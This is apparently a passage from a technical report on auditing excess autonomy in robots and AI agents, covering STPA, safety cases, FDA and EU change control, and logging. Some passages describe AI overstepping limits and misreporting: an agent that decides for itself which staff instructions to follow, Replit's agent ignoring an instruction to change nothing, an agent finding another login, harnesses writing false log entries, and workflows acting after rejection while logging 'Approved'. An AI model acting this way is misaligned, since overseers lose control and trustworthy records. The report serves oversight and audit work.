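|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | The robot waits in the lobby without calling and blocks the way for beds |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The robot calls the last free lift |
| Wrong time or order | The robot calls from the far end of the ward, and the lift stands empty until it arrives |
| Wrong duration | The robot holds the lift doors open after it has got out |

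**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these could happen. Suppose the hospital has three lifts, and the lift controller doesn't confirm that it has received a call. The robot repeats its call every 10 seconds in case the last one was lost. The controller treats each attempt as a new call and sends another lift. After 20 seconds, one robot has all three lifts, although neither machine has a fault.

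This scenario shows that the auditor's limit in the table is too weak. The robot counts only one open call, and three calls are well below 20 an hour. If the lift controller enforced the limit instead, three robots with one call each could still take every lift. A better rule is that the controller never gives a robot the last free lift. Like the limit on the redesigned MCAS, this rule holds no matter how many commands arrive. However, a robot carrying urgent medicine may wait a long time when the lifts are busy, so the hospital also needs a way for a porter to collect the medicine.

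### How well does STPA work?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson created STPA, so comparisons by people with no stake in it would carry more weight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. It cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents.

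Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA on MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that support patients who are too weak to hold their position during breast X-rays. Staff can't hold these patients in place because of the radiation. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, so the team rewrote the requirements to make safety depend less on people avoiding these errors. They also used SHARD, a method that prompts analysts with the words *omission*, *commission*, *early*, *late* and *value*. Of the five, *commission*, in which a robot acts without a valid trigger, is the closest to excess autonomy. The team had tested the prototype on a mannequin and a colleague, so it is still unknown whether the new requirements protect real patients.

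Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI systems that people might lose control of. Their table connects properties of AI, such as speed, deception and changes through learning, to the ways control can fail. An analyst uses its rows as prompts when looking for causal scenarios.

They tried the table on an invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. In one scenario, the staff tell the agent to flag every message containing a certain term. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the people who check its flags with false alarms, so it stops flagging the term. If the staff then force it to comply, they may make the system less safe. The agent's judgement may be better than theirs, but nobody meant to let it choose which instructions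 to follow, so this scenario also involves excess autonomy.

Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to use, and many of its rows applied. But they wrote both the table and the case, and they didn't try another method on the same problem. The exercise is good evidence that analysts can use the approach on an AI system, but it can't show that the approach finds more hazards than others do. The exercise covered only the simplest arrangement, in which people control a system that contains an AI. It left out groups of interacting agents, systems that modify their own training, controllers made up of people and AI together, and every stage before operation. Leaving out those earlier stages matters most here, because much excess autonomy arises during design.

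Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, studied a more realistic case, a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. One of the eight hazards they identify is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. They also describe how a safety team could correctly decide to stop an agent but act too late because the team's own approval procedure took too long. They analyzed a generic company using public documents, so they couldn't confirm that any of this happens in practice.

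### Safety cases that state a scope

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It is useful for controlling scope because the evidence supports the argument only for that use and environment.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), makes those limits explicit by splitting the main safety claim in two. Developers argue that the system is safe inside a defined operating context, which consists of its surroundings, its autonomous capabilities and the scenarios it will meet. They argue separately that it remains safe outside that context. To do so, they must show that the system recognises the context's boundary, handles crossing it in either direction, and can keep risk low outside it.

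For the robot, the defined context would be its routes on floors 2 to 4. If it kept its original credential, the writers of the safety case would have to show either that something else keeps it off the other five floors or that it is safe there. Replacing the credential is easier than making that argument, so the supplier has a reason to replace it. The lift can still take the robot to floor 6, since the hospital accepted this for six months. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the robot notices when the doors open on the wrong floor and then stays in the lift or waits somewhere harmless.

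Components that use machine learning have their own York guidance, AMLAS. According to McDermid and colleagues, it starts by defining the learned component's role in the whole system, then covers its requirements, data, training and testing, and ends with a check that the results still hold on the real hardware. A related York method looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if the system perceived the world perfectly. This is close to a direct search for excess autonomy because it excludes every error that better sensors would fix.

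A safety case states a system's limits but doesn't enforce them, so somebody still has to change the credential. The York guidance on whole systems covers only work done before deployment and applies to one system at a time. It includes a robot's encounters with other machines, but not the extra risks of several systems working together, so it would only partly cover the shared map.

Reviewers have no firm standard for how much evidence is enough. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* (SASWG, 2022), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, uses terms like "appropriate" so that it can apply in many industries. McDermid and colleagues complain that such guidelines lack objective criteria, and admit that their own approach isn't precise about the amount of evidence either.

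### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an AI agent can operate, on a scale of five user roles from operator to observer. The certificate would apply to one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, in one environment. Other developers and agents could read it in the agent's metadata. The issuer might be a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company.

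The developer would apply for a certificate by submitting a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply for renewal.

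Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets the highest level. If not, a person provides more help in each round, starting with approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. They prefer this to reading the agent's code, which takes fewer resources but doesn't show how the agent and its user interact.

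The test may fail to distinguish agents that can't complete a task alone from agents designed not to. Suppose one agent waits for approval before each payment, and another pays without asking but often picks the wrong account. Both fail alone and succeed once a person approves or rejects each payment, so both could get the same level, even though only the first is designed not to pay unsupervised. An issuer could tell them apart by also recording what each agent did in the round without a person.

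A level also doesn't indicate how much access a credential gives. But the certificate would refer to a definite set of specifications, and if the issuer required developers to include every credential in it, preparing the application would amount to doing the second step of the audit.

### The removal test

A simple way to find unneeded permissions is to withdraw them one at a time and run every required task after each withdrawal. The auditor restores a permission only if a task fails without it, and continues until only needed permissions remain.

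When permissions overlap, an auditor should test the broadest ones first. Suppose the robot has a master credential, a credential for corridor doors and another for the pharmacy door. If the auditor withdraws the corridor credential first, the robot uses the master credential and every delivery succeeds. The same happens with the pharmacy credential. Deliveries then fail when the auditor withdraws the master credential, so the robot keeps the most dangerous of the three. If the auditor withdraws the master credential first, deliveries still succeed and the robot keeps only the two narrow credentials.

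A failed task shows only that the robot needs some part of the permission. The robot can't deliver anything without a door credential, but this doesn't mean it needs access to 140 doors. The auditor also has to try narrower versions, such as a credential for one floor at a time.

Ordinary trial runs can also make a permission look useless when a rare task depends on it. If the robot needs a certain fire door in one delivery out of 200, the chance that 100 trial deliveries never require it is

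$$(1 - 1/200)^{100} \approx 0.61.$$

If a delivery robot is tested only on ordinary deliveries, its ability to reroute may look unnecessary. The auditor would probably remove it, and the robot would get stuck the first time a corridor closed. It is better to list the rare tasks and stage each one than to run more ordinary deliveries. Emergency functions need particular care because they are meant for situations that a normal trial doesn't include.

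With an AI agent, the auditor also has to check how it completed the task. If the agent still succeeds after the auditor removes its database login, it may not have needed the login, or it may have found another one. If it found another, the auditor has discovered a permission missing from the inventory.

### What these methods miss

A configuration file shows which doors the robot's credential opens, but not whether its learned navigation would lead it to follow a nurse through a propped-open door. The problem is much greater for an agent with a code shell, because the inventory lists the shell as a single item however many things the agent can do with it.

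Auditors can deal with part of this by counting a restriction only if it would hold whatever the model tried to do. A credential that doesn't open the pharmacy door counts as long as the door is shut. An instruction to stay out of the pharmacy doesn't count, because the model may ignore it, as Replit's coding agent ignored a user's instruction to change nothing. Any action that only the model's choices prevent belongs in the granted scope until tests suggest otherwise, and tests give limited reassurance. If the robot passes a propped-open door 60 times without going through, the auditor still can't rule out that it would go through about one time in 20.

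Auditors also tend to share the designers' blind spots, because they get their documents, diagrams and lists of required tasks from the designers. STPA doesn't remove this problem. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones people consider. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis that guarantees a complete list of hazards.

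Using two analysts who don't talk to each other gives a rough idea of how much is missing. If one finds $n_1$ hazards, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

If the two analysts list 12 and 10 hazards, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. They have found 14 between them, so perhaps one is missing. The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second. Two engineers who have read the same specification tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap $m$ too large and the estimate too low. The second analyst should therefore have a different view of the system. For example, a porter who takes patients to theatre may think of the lifts before either engineer does.

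## Which changes to a learning system need a fresh approval?

A pre-release audit covers one version of a system. If the developers retrain the model a month later, somebody has to decide whether the audit still applies. *Change control* is the set of rules for making that decision, and it should catch any growth in the system's scope between audits.

Reviewing every update would stop a lot of useful learning. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) reports that the US had authorised over 1,250 medical devices that use AI by July 2025, about 300 more than 11 months earlier. If manufacturers retrained each device every three months and every version needed a full review, regulators would have to do over 5,000 reviews a year. Urgent fixes would have to wait for review too. For example, a three-month review would have delayed Waymo's first school bus remedy, although a review of the faulty release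 might have made that remedy unnecessary.

Small changes can add up if nobody reviews them. Suppose a hospital monitor detects 95% of emergencies, and its manufacturer accepts any retrained version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates the monitor may detect only 85%, although every version passed. If the manufacturer compares every version with the original instead, the total loss can't exceed one point. This comparison works only for qualities that somebody measures, and often nobody has thought to measure excess autonomy.

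### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes at the same time as the device. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, and if the FDA authorises it, changes that follow the plan need no further application. Congress put this into law in December 2022. The current guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a version from December 2024. Both recommend that a plan have three parts:

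- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change.
- The *modification protocol* covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

Such a plan is close to a written statement of a device's learning freedom. In the December 2024 guidance, the FDA also asked manufacturers to test each new version of a device against both the original and the previous version, which limits the kind of drift in the monitor example. The impact assessment has to describe how the changes affect one another and what they do together. The lender had no such step, and its three small changes together let a new customer borrow £1,500 without an income check.

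The rules also limit drift between companies. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, a rival must compare its product with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared the changed device in a later application, rivals can use that version for comparison, so drift can continue, though more slowly.

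Plans are optional, and they can cover devices that update themselves without a person approving each change. FDA staff confirmed this in a January 2025 webinar and suggested that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates. A manufacturer must say whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's device will adapt to its own patients.

### What falls outside a plan

A plan can't change what a device is for. The FDA illustrates this and other limits with hypothetical devices. One analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add phones whose cameras meet a stated standard. The manufacturer needs no new application to add two phones that pass the tests, but it does need one to add a heat-sensing camera or to offer a version that gives results directly to patients.

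Another device checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer retrains it on the same images to also detect collapsed lungs, and it performs equally well at both tasks. It still needs a new application, because nobody at the FDA has considered how the second task should work in a hospital.

A planned change can fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't carry it out as the plan describes. In a third example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. However, the manufacturer has to use a different standard from the plan's for deciding which answers are correct, so the change needs a new application. This is strict but sensible, since the authorised pass mark may mean little under a different standard.

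The approach also has drawbacks. A fourth device highlights possible abnormalities in shoulder ultrasounds of adults and children. After retraining, it works better for some of the children, and the manufacturer wants to say so on the label. The plan didn't include this, so the manufacturer must apply again, even though the device already serves these patients. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* confirms that some changes still need a new application under the August 2025 version.

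If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines.

Retesting is a weaker point. The plan should state that a version which fails its tests won't be released and that the manufacturer will record the failure. The manufacturer may repeat the tests if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer produces and tests ten equally bad versions. The chance that at least one passes is

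$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

An inspector who sees only the successful test would have no reason to worry, so the records of the nine failures are as important as the record of the pass.

### A monitor that learned to predict

The FDA's most useful example for excess autonomy is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain it to give fewer false alarms. After one retraining, the model detects as many emergencies as before and gives the same rate of false alarms, but the manufacturer notices that it can now also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer needs a new application.

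The planned tests didn't reveal the change, because both measured rates stayed the same. Someone happened to notice it. If the manufacturer had noticed and decided not to advertise the ability, it would be less clear whether the change needed a fresh approval. A change outside the plan needs an application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and early alarms could affect both. Nurses might treat a patient who is still stable, or see nothing wrong and learn to ignore the alarm. However, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change needs an application, and it can't judge this if it never notices the early alarms.

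Running stored patient data through the updated model would help, and the FDA's list of questions for manufacturers includes whether they will do this. Suppose the old and new versions each sound 200 alarms on a year of recordings, for the same patients, but the new version sounds 40 of them before the patient's condition worsens. The totals match, but a reviewer who compares the two versions alarm by alarm will find the 40 early ones and can ask whether anyone wanted them. This comparison finds only differences that arise in the recorded situations, so the new version could still behave differently with a kind of patient the hospital didn't see that year.

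### The same monitor under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets most of its requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in certain regulated products. These systems need a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

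Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. This resembles the FDA's approach, but a government agency doesn't always review the plan. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, such as recruitment, providers assess their own systems, even when a change requires a fresh assessment.

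If the monitor counts as high-risk, the need for a fresh approval depends on whether the early alarms affect its compliance with the Act, because its stated purpose hasn't changed. The Act requires accuracy and effective human oversight, among other things. If the instructions for nurses define an alarm as a sign that the patient is unstable now, retraining has made them wrong, and the provider would struggle to argue that oversight is unaffected. If the provider's original documents said that the model "may become better at recognising instability", it could argue that it had planned the change. A vaguer plan can cover more changes that nobody intended.

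Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The rule should cover systems like the pneumonia model, which would have changed which patients got intensive care and then learned from the results. It doesn't prescribe a test for finding such feedback loops.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Union says the changes were needed partly because technical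 standards and national arrangements for assessment were late.

The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to leave older products unchanged, which might mean withholding a safety improvement. A company could also make many changes and argue that each was insignificant.

The European Union regulates cars and aircraft mostly under their own sectors' laws rather than the Act, and says those laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to the Act's. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group and changed the civil aviation regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

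### Cars and aircraft

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates in countries that apply the UN's system of vehicle approval, including EU members and Japan. The US doesn't apply it, so it didn't cover Waymo's updates there. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound process for managing updates. For each update, it must record whether any approved system is affected and whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that the vehicle lacked when it was approved. If an approved system is affected, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests.

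Suppose a carmaker retrains a lane-keeping system that used to stop behind a broken-down lorry, and the new version drives onto the hard shoulder to get past. Its purpose is still to keep the car moving safely along the motorway, but it now has a function that the authority never considered. The carmaker should notify the authority, but its engineers may not realise this if they record the update as "better handling of stationary vehicles".

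A related rule, UN Regulation No. 157, sets safety requirements for automated lane-keeping. Negotiators had planned a June 2026 vote on a global regulation for automated driving systems in general.

If the authority does ask for more tests, it shouldn't just repeat the old ones. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport organisation, warns that manufacturers may fit their systems too closely to known test scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and choose some at random. This would also make the tests more likely to cover situations that the retrained system handles differently.

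European aviation has the most restrictive approach to learning. The 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that developers have trained and frozen before approval, so it provides no route for approving a model that learns in service. A manufacturer can retrain a model on the ground, but the result is a change to an approved design. European rules classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's airworthiness, and companies with the right approval can sign off minor changes themselves. All other changes are major and generally need EASA's approval.

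Suppose a camera-based landing aid used to switch itself off over snow-covered runways but offers guidance there after retraining. This would probably be a major change, because pilots could rely on the aid in conditions that nobody had assessed. But here too, the company classifies the change first, and it can do so correctly only if it knows about the new behaviour.

| Rules | When the retrained system needs review | When it doesn't | Status in December 2026 |
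|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plans | The new behaviour is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The change and the method both follow the authorised plan | In use; plans are optional |
| EU AI Act | Nobody planned the change, and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | The provider planned and assessed it, or it affects neither | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
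| UN Regulation No. 156 | The update affects an approved system | The manufacturer records that no approved system is affected | In force where countries apply it |
| European aviation | The change is major | A qualified company finds the change minor and approves it | The guidance covers only frozen models |

In all four cases, the developer has to notice the wider behaviour before the rules can help. Noticing isn't always enough, since Boeing knew about MCAS's wider authority and still didn't redo the safety analysis. A rule requiring developers to compare the old and new versions and show someone else the differences would depend less on their judgement of what is significant.

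### How well the rules work in practice

The effects of these rules are much less well documented than their wording. The figure of 1,250 authorised devices doesn't distinguish those with a change control plan from those without. The FDA recommends that each device's public summary describe its plan, so a researcher could count the plans by reading the summaries. The count would show how many manufacturers use such plans, but not whether their devices stay safe after updates.

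That question is harder for an outsider to answer. When a manufacturer makes a change under its plan, it records the change in its own files and doesn't have to apply to the FDA. It is supposed to summarise past changes if it later applies for something else, but the agency doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The FDA recommends that manufacturers update a device's label with its current performance and a description of each change. If they do, researchers could compare successive labels for the same device, but they would see only the measures that the manufacturer chose. For the monitor, these were the two that hadn't changed.

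The EU's rules have no such record because they don't apply yet. Their postponement is still some evidence about feasibility, since a rule that depends on technical standards can't work well before those standards exist.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

All four regimes start from a change to the system, but the evidence for a system can also stop applying when only its surroundings change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes adjusting an agent's authority whenever the evidence for it changes, whatever the cause.

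The person responsible for the agent, its owner, first sets a limit that the agent's authority can never exceed. Software then works out what the agent may currently do within that limit, using only evidence that is both valid and applicable. A test report is valid if it is genuine and up to date, but it is not applicable if the test took place in different conditions. The software checks which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports, then applies the owner's policy to decide how much authority those claims justify.

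Suppose a company lets a trading agent place orders of up to £50,000, based on tests in which prices moved by less than 3% a day. If prices start moving by 8% a day, those tests no longer apply, even though the agent and its permissions haven't changed. The software could lower the limit to £5,000, require a person to approve each order, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. If the agent later passes tests in volatile markets, the software can raise the limit again, up to the ceiling. Retraining the agent, or letting it rewrite its own instructions, may also prompt a review of the evidence supporting its permissions.

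Actions that have been approved but not yet carried out are a separate problem. If eight orders of £40,000 were queued when the limit fell, a program that relied on the earlier approvals would send all £320,000. Shajari's design numbers each state of authority, adding one whenever the authority changes. Each approved order carries the number that was current when the agent got permission. Just before orders reach the broker, a checkpoint rejects any with an old number, so all eight would need fresh approval.

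Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading. The tests checked that the software refused actions by default, reduced authority when evidence stopped applying, restored it when the evidence recovered, and blocked outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. They show that the mechanism can work as intended there, but Shajari doesn't claim they show that it prevents harm.

The design also needs someone to record the conditions that each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody wrote down that the trading tests assumed calm markets, the software would not lower the limit when prices jumped. These records can be incomplete, just as specifications of the agent's behaviour can.

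If the software wrongly reduces the agent's authority, the company loses some trades until somebody corrects the mistake, whereas a wrong increase gives the agent freedom that no person decided to give it at that moment. The ceiling limits the damage, but a manager who set it for the best conditions may not want the agent to reach it just because it passed one test. An owner could let the software reduce authority on its own and require a person to approve each increase. That would mean more approval requests, but far fewer than requiring approval for every order.

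## How can an audit find excess autonomy in a system already in use?

Once a system is in use, an auditor can repeat the five steps of the pre-release audit on its current configuration, which may include permissions it didn't have at release. The auditor can also read the operating record, where a single entry can prove that the system went outside its intended scope. Finding no such entry is much weaker evidence that the system has no excess autonomy, because the record covers only what the system has done, not everything it could do.

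### What a log must hold

Suppose the shop's email agent issues its first refund, of £400, after a year in use. To work out whether anyone meant it to, and what else it could have done, an auditor needs five things from the log:

| The log holds | In the shop | Without it, the auditor can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | The customer's message, the order and the time | Whether the managers meant the agent to act in such a case |
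| The options available | The agent's tools and credentials at that moment, with any limits on them | Whether it could also have refunded £4,000 |
| The action | A refund of £400 on a particular order | How far the agent went |
| The approval, if any | Who approved it, when, for what amount and on what conditions | Whether a person agreed to this refund |
| The versions | The model, its instructions, the software around it and its permission settings | Whether the evidence applies to the system now in use |

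The log can give a version number for the configuration instead of listing every option at every step, provided somebody keeps a copy of that version. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to an outside lawyer. An auditor needs the configuration to see that the agent could email any address, and the delivery log to see what it sent in March.

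*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected. If the shop's agent had planned a refund in February and dropped the plan, an auditor reading the log could have checked the agent's refund permission before the agent used it.

Approvals need the most detailed records. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an email to a press address. But the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the firm's policy. An approval can also stop being valid when circumstances change. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested a banking agent with a transfer that a person had approved only if a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then made the transfer invalid,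 but the software sent it anyway in all four trials with each of three models. Those transfers would have looked proper in a log that recorded only the approval and not its condition.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that an auditor can't reach a verdict on an action if a required log field is missing. The auditor should report the gap and count the action as neither a violation nor a pass. Full logs contain customers' private messages, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests encrypting some fields and restricting who can read them and for what purpose.

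Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the EU's AI Act will require those systems to allow automatic logging. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. A company could therefore keep extensive logs that omit the permission settings.

### Black box recorders

In 2021 an international group that included Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University proposed a "black box" recorder for every autonomous system, including robot lawnmowers. According to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), the group also wanted companies to publish the recorded data so that outsiders could study failures. The group relied on insurers, courts and customers to push companies to adopt recorders, and did not ask governments to require them.

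*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a technical standard for data recorders in robots that deal directly with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. The draft has fields for sensor readings, movements, commands, and decisions with their reasons. But nearly all of these are optional, as is the robot's version number, and no standard field covers the options available or a person's approval. A recorder that followed the draft could help explain why a care robot bumped into a patient, but might not show whether anyone had meant the robot to be able to enter the room.

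Recorders also overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives typical capacities of 17 to 25 hours for aircraft and as little as 30 seconds for cars. That may be enough to reconstruct a crash, but the system may have gained the permission that led to it months earlier. Permission changes are infrequent and records of them take up little space, so a designer could keep those records permanently and overwrite only the bulky sensor data.

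### Who writes the log

An agent's log usually comes from its *harness*, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected them all and logged neither the calls nor the rejection. This left gaps in the logs of 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests. An auditor searching those logs for attempts to use an unintended permission would miss any attempt among the rejected calls.

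A digital seal on the log doesn't solve this, because it shows only that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false entries in 28 runs, the seal check passed every time. Among careful readers, the best AI noticed about half of the logs that the researchers had altered in one place, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the model's messages and the computer's processes outside the harness's control, then compared the two records in both directions. With the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on longer work. It also can't reveal a permission the agent has never used, since it appears in neither record, so the auditor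 still needs the stored configuration to find unused permissions.

### Steps and whole tasks

Counting steps can make a system look much better behaved than counting tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and each stays in scope with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The whole task stays in scope with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

About 39% of tasks therefore include at least one step outside the intended scope, although 99% of steps are fine.

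Out-of-scope steps may not occur independently of each other. If they make up 1% of all steps and each task has 50 steps, there is an average of half an out-of-scope step per task. But if they always come in runs of ten, only 5% of tasks contain any. An auditor therefore can't work out the share of affected tasks from the share of out-of-scope steps, and has to count the affected tasks directly.

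In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's purchasing log, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, to judge which steps an agent could reasonably take without a person. A step qualified if the log contained at least 50 examples of the same situation, the sums involved weren't too large, and the next step was predictable enough.

They measured predictability with *Shannon entropy*. If the possible next steps in a situation have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

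$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A situation that always leads to the same next step has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely next steps give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Three next steps with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% give 1.5 bits.

| Highest entropy allowed | Steps that qualified | Cases that qualified from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |

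The average case had just over five decisions. If decisions had been independent, all five would have qualified in about 20% of cases at the looser limit ($0.722^5$) and 4% at the stricter one. The actual shares were higher because qualifying decisions tended to occur in the same cases. A few common situations also made a large difference. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 situations with entropies between 1.5 and 2 bits accounted for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them.

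A manager who approves an agent because it can "handle 72% of the steps" may not realise that half the cases will still need a person. The manager might then remove the approval points that keep interrupting those cases, giving the agent freedom that the analysis did not support.

Entropy measures how predictable a step is, not whether anyone wants a machine to take it. If tired clerks approve every invoice without reading it, approval has an entropy of zero and looks ideal for automation, even though the company added that step so that a person would use judgement. An agent may also do poorly on steps that qualify. Pal and Bhattacharya tested a simple agent that always chose the most common next step. At the 2-bit limit, 42.3% of the test cases qualified throughout, but the agent matched every recorded step in only 16.1%. Some of its other choices may have been acceptable, since the steps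 of a purchase can often happen in more than one order.

### What a clean record proves

As with the developer's 750 clean sessions, $n$ independent trips without a violation leave a violation rate of up to about $3/n$ possible at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the fact that $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 robotaxi trips and finds no violations. If the fleet makes 90,000 trips a day, the record is still compatible with up to

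$$90{,}000 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 27$$

violations a day. The true number may be zero.

Bringing the limit down to one a day would take 270,000 clean trips, which this fleet makes in three days. Collecting enough trips is therefore fairly easy, but it is harder to ensure that they are good evidence. If the auditor's checks detect only half of all violations, the limit doubles to 54 a day. If the company updated the software after the first 8,000 of the 10,000 trips, only 2,000 used the current version, and the limit becomes 135. Evidence about one kind of action also doesn't transfer to another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, with separate evidence for each.

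A large number of trips can prove little about a system's autonomy, as Uber's record in Tempe shows. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that Uber's test cars had driven the circuit where Elaine Herzberg died about 50,000 times. But human operators could take over in emergencies, and Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. The trips therefore didn't show how one fixed version would drive without help. The car's camera recorded the operator looking away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, but Uber had no formal system for checking operators' attention, so this evidence became useful only after the crash.

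### Testing rare conditions

Suppose one trip in 2,000 meets a closed lane. The 10,000 clean trips then include only about five closures. With so few cases the $3/n$ shortcut is inaccurate, but the exact calculation gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45.$$

The cars could be entering 45% of closed lanes, and a record this short would still show no entries 5% of the time. Lowering that 45% limit to 1% would take about 300 closures with no entries, or about 600,000 ordinary trips. The company could instead set up 300 closures on a test track, varying the cones, the light and the traffic. Staged tests can cover only conditions that somebody thinks of, so the auditor still needs hazard analysis and incident reports to choose those conditions.

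The people supervising an AI agent may rarely reject its requests, in which case a workflow that ignores their answer looks almost the same as one that obeys it. Deng and colleagues tested for this difference in 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting software services. They ran each workflow twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and intercepted the outgoing requests so the tests had no real effects.

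Four of the 59 workflows carried out the action after the reviewer rejected it. Three never checked the reviewer's answer, and the fourth followed its rejection path but wrote "Approved" in the record. All four had an approval step, so an auditor who only looked for one would have passed them. The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so 4 in 59 is not an estimate for business workflows in general.

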